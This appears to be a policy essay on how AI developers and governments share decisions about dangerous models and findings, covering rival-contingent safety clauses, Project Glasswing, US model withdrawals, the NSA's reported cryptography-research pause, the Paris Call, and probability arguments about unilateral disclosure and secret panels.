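Some developers' safety rules take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models pass certain levels of capability. Anthropic added a footnote to the October 2024 version saying that it might lower these requirements if another developer passed such a level without equivalent safeguards and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate.

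Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

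Such clauses have a reasonable purpose. A safeguard that frustrates legitimate users may do little good if attackers can easily use a rival's model instead. But small contributions add up when several developers reason the same way. Suppose that two of five developers each accept a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two accept 2%, and one accepts 10%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 15%. If the four careful developers relax their standards to match the fifth, the chance rises to 41%. If they relax only to 9%, it is still 38%.

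If all five models enabled the same attack, their risks would overlap, and the fifth developer's release would already have done most of the damage. This suggests a narrower clause, under which a developer could relax its safeguards only against specific kinds of misuse that a rival's model already makes easy. A rival's carelessness about hacking, for example, is no reason to weaken protections against biological weapons or to be less careful about losing control of one's own model.

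Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not make this depend on whether rivals stopped too, and Anthropic did not wait for another company before postponing its training run. However, he wrote in the same sentence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two commitments would conflict if China was close behind when Anthropic concluded that AI could not be built safely.

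### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The prediction that someone else will take a risky step is not a reason for a well-meaning actor with nothing to gain to take it first, though people often use this justification. Acting changes nothing if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the actor's choice determines whether the step is taken, so the actor should be more cautious.

The argument therefore needs a further claim beyond the existence of a rival, such as that the actor would act more safely than the rival or that defenders need the result sooner. Such claims can be true. For example, a developer with good safeguards may do some good by drawing customers away from a worse model. But it has to show that its version is safer and that its release will not push rivals to move faster.

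Predictions about rivals can also be wrong, as those of Joliot-Curie's group were in 1939. Suppose five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly believing that a rival is about to publish. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of them makes this mistake. If one developer publishes for this reason, it causes the release it expected from a rival, and the other four can then truthfully say that the capability is already public.

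For this reason, a general belief that progress is inevitable should count for very little. Better evidence would be a named rival with a working model of similar ability and a published release date, as Moonshot had for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Even then, timing matters. Releasing first is nearly harmless if the rival will publish in eleven days, but if the rival is a year away, holding back leaves time to prepare. A rival's capability is also weak evidence of what groups without access to its model can do. In Commey's terms, a state may already have a substitute when opportunists have none, so publishing would give the opportunists nearly all of the new capability.

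Expectations about others can also encourage restraint, as they did for some people in Falk and colleagues' experiment with mice. If developers had credible evidence that rivals were holding back, fewer could say their own restraint was pointless.

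## Joint limits on AI models and findings

In 2026, individual developers began to lose sole control over decisions about the most dangerous AI models and their findings. As a small first step, Anthropic limited access that spring to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations that defend important systems. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

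Anthropic still made the decision itself. Its partners could use the model but had no vote on who else should get it. Glasswing also did not bind other developers. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, could also build complete cyberattacks.

Five months is a useful head start only if defenders can work quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That means about 4% were marked as fixed. The ledger may lag behind the repairs, and maintainers may have dealt with the worst flaws first, but the model was clearly finding flaws much faster than people were fixing them. Anthropic and the maintainers also have to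 keep each flaw's details secret until someone fixes it.

Anthropic's partners never hold the weights, unlike the researchers who downloaded LLaMA, so Anthropic can cut off a careless partner's access. The main disadvantage is to organisations that Anthropic did not select, such as a small software company that would have liked to test its own product.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get access to the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two companies had now restricted access, each based on its own assessment of its own model's danger.

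### The American measures of June

The US government began to take part in these judgments in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That maximum is nearly three times as long as the British and American institutes had with Kimi K3. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, so a developer could in principle hear the government's concerns and release the model anyway.

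That same month, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and such a request is harder to refuse when the government has recently forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

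The order applied to one company, Anthropic, for 19 days. Its customers lost access to the models, and all other developers learned that the same could happen to them. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended "with little warning".

Under a licensing system, a developer would normally know what standard it has to meet, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The government could publish deadlines and a way to appeal while keeping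 the tests secret. There is a case for keeping them secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass them.

Even a fair licensing system would cover only part of the field. Of the six or so developers near the frontier, four are American and two are Chinese. If the four American developers also needed approval from a single government reviewer as accurate as they are, the chance that at least one of the six makes a release worth −1 would fall from 65% to 35%, assuming everyone's errors are independent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two Chinese developers, which have a 29% chance between them of making such a release.

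Export controls also work best on closed models, because those releases are the easiest to reverse. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the order would have come too late. A government that relies on withdrawing models after release might therefore make open weights more attractive to a developer that fears interference.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Later in the year the dispute spread from models to their discoveries. Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else on the internet. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI models had become good enough at mathematics to look for faster ways to solve them.

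At first Anthropic published what it found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack by Mythos Preview that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. This was close to an ideal outcome, because the flaw became public before anyone depended on HAWK.

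The next findings concerned encryption already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers.

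By then the government had apparently asked for more than careful disclosure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to people who spoke to The New York Times. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story that relies on two unnamed people, reports that Google paused as well, and one of the two said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all three companies had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

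On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting this. The eight companies agreed on how to defend themselves, which is much easier than agreeing on what research to stop.

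The NSA is considering stricter measures that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

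#### Whether to stop looking

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to understand it and make repairs. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though it is not obvious which side of this question that interest favours.

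Her distinction fits the unilateralist's curse well. Publishing a method for breaking a code is irreversible, but a company that has only discovered one can still decide what to do with it. Discovery also carries a risk, because spies can steal the method. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China will do so.

Suppose that an adversary will find a certain weakness on its own in 18 months, and that defenders need 12 months to replace the affected systems once they know about it. If an American company finds the weakness now and tells only the defenders, they finish with six months to spare. If the company pauses for eight months first, the defenders finish two months too late.

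Theft complicates this. If there is a 30% chance that the adversary steals the result as soon as it exists, starting now leaves systems exposed for 3.6 months on average. Pausing for eight months without reducing that chance raises the average to five months. If the company uses the pause to improve its security and cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the average falls to three months, slightly better than starting now. The NSA's request therefore makes most sense if laboratories use the pause to improve their security, and an open-ended halt is hard to defend.

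Geo News reports that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the two unnamed people, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic knew of a weakness by October, a Chinese developer 90 days behind might find it in January, though a general lag does not mean that a Chinese developer will find any particular weakness 90 days later. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries do not depend on one lucky team. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, but they expect to finish only in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Many other organisations will probably take longer.

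Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. The American government's failed attempt to control encryption programs in the 1990s supports his view. But a temporary lead can be valuable even if a permanent monopoly is impossible. His stronger objection is that the rules would slow the people who report weaknesses to defenders without slowing anyone else.

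The restrictions also burden individual scientists. The US government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and bar them from seeing it. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the research only to American staff, leaving fewer people to spot mistakes.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was meant to bring together countries that the American measures leave out. French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people joined by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they commit to a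 common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Amazon, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign either, so only two of the roughly six developers near the frontier made the commitment.

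The signatories promised ways to shut models down, external testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. This seems fair, since a signatory could release a model after a worrying test result without clearly breaking its word. The declaration required very little of its signatories, which probably explains why they could agree on it in a day.

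The promise to share alerts may be the most useful part. A developer that hears about an accident with a rival's model has a reason to lower its estimate of its own model, even if it distrusts the rival's opinions. The alert helps only if it arrives before the next release and contains enough detail to act on.

### How the arrangements compare with the theory

| Arrangement | Who decided | Whom it bound | Who could still act alone |
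|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic and its partners | Other developers |
| Voluntary pre-release access | The developer, formally | Nobody, formally | Any developer willing to ignore the government |
| Export-control order | The Commerce Department | Anthropic | Other developers |
| Reported encryption pause | The NSA, by request | Up to three American companies | Foreign developers, and anyone who leaks |
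| Paris Call | Each signatory | The signatories, by promise | Any developer |

These arrangements mostly reduced the number of Americans who could act alone. Under each of them, foreign developers or people who already knew a secret could still do so.

All five involved some information sharing, the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues would usually try first. But they mean mutual sharing, which gives every actor a similar estimate. In the American measures, evidence goes mainly from the companies to the government. A company that learns only that officials are worried has to trust their judgment, and cannot tell whether they have noticed something it missed.

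The NSA's proposed first look would make it close to a designated decider. Such a decider should be unbiased, but the NSA has a reason to be biased. It is responsible for protecting American systems, but it also breaks codes, and a weakness soon stops being useful for spying once everyone knows about it.

If a company and the NSA must both favour publishing a finding, and their errors are independent, a disclosure worth +1 has a 71% chance of going ahead. If the NSA's estimates are too low by one standard deviation, the chance falls to 42%. The same bias lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure worth −1 from 2.5% to 0.4%. That trade-off may be good for a method that could break the encryption of every bank, but it is bad for a finding that mainly gives people a reason to replace old software.

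Nobody held a vote in any of these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI could have asked a panel of cryptographers, operators of affected systems and the NSA to vote on how much to disclose. The NSA could still have presented its evidence, but it would have had to persuade panel members who have no use for a secret weakness.

### Deciding in secret

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects mainly to how few people took part. The government announced that some encryption was weak but would not say which. NIST, the agency in charge of civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke, so the people best able to criticise the decision have a strong reason not to.

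He also raises the possibility that the NSA may have already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help make these decisions, since the whole economy bears the risk if someone else finds the weakness.

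Secrecy did not keep people calm either. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the announcement. Soghoian worries that companies will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned change and can take down important systems.

The obvious objection is that wide consultation would give the secret away, and the events of that week support it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told people to replace. He inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack a common type of encryption, based on *elliptic curves*, without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, reported hearing much the same from a source he considered reliable. The head of Cloudflare, which the government or the labs had briefed, advised people to assume that two of the main methods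 were affected. All three may be wrong, but attackers could read the same posts, and a rival laboratory can use even a vague hint to decide where to direct its computing power.

Schneier's source, if accurate, was a familiar kind of lone actor. Many people knew the secret and most kept it, but one decided that the public should know a little more. Each person added to a consultation can make the same choice, which limits how large a secret panel should be. Suppose publishing a finding would be worth −1, the panel decides by majority vote, and each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding.

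| Panel members | Panel wrongly votes to publish | Somebody leaks | Finding gets out either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 14.1% |

The best group size here is five, or eleven if each member has only a 0.1% chance of leaking. In both cases the finding is less likely to get out than if one person decides alone, so the danger of leaks is a good argument against asking hundreds of people but not against asking five.

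A panel of five would still be a small group deciding in secret, and most of the public would have no better reason to trust it than to trust the NSA. But its membership could be public and could include people with no stake in spying or in selling AI. The panel could also set a date for publishing its reasons, after the affected systems are out of use, as Gregory Breit planned to eventually publish the withheld fission papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given a date for releasing their methods.
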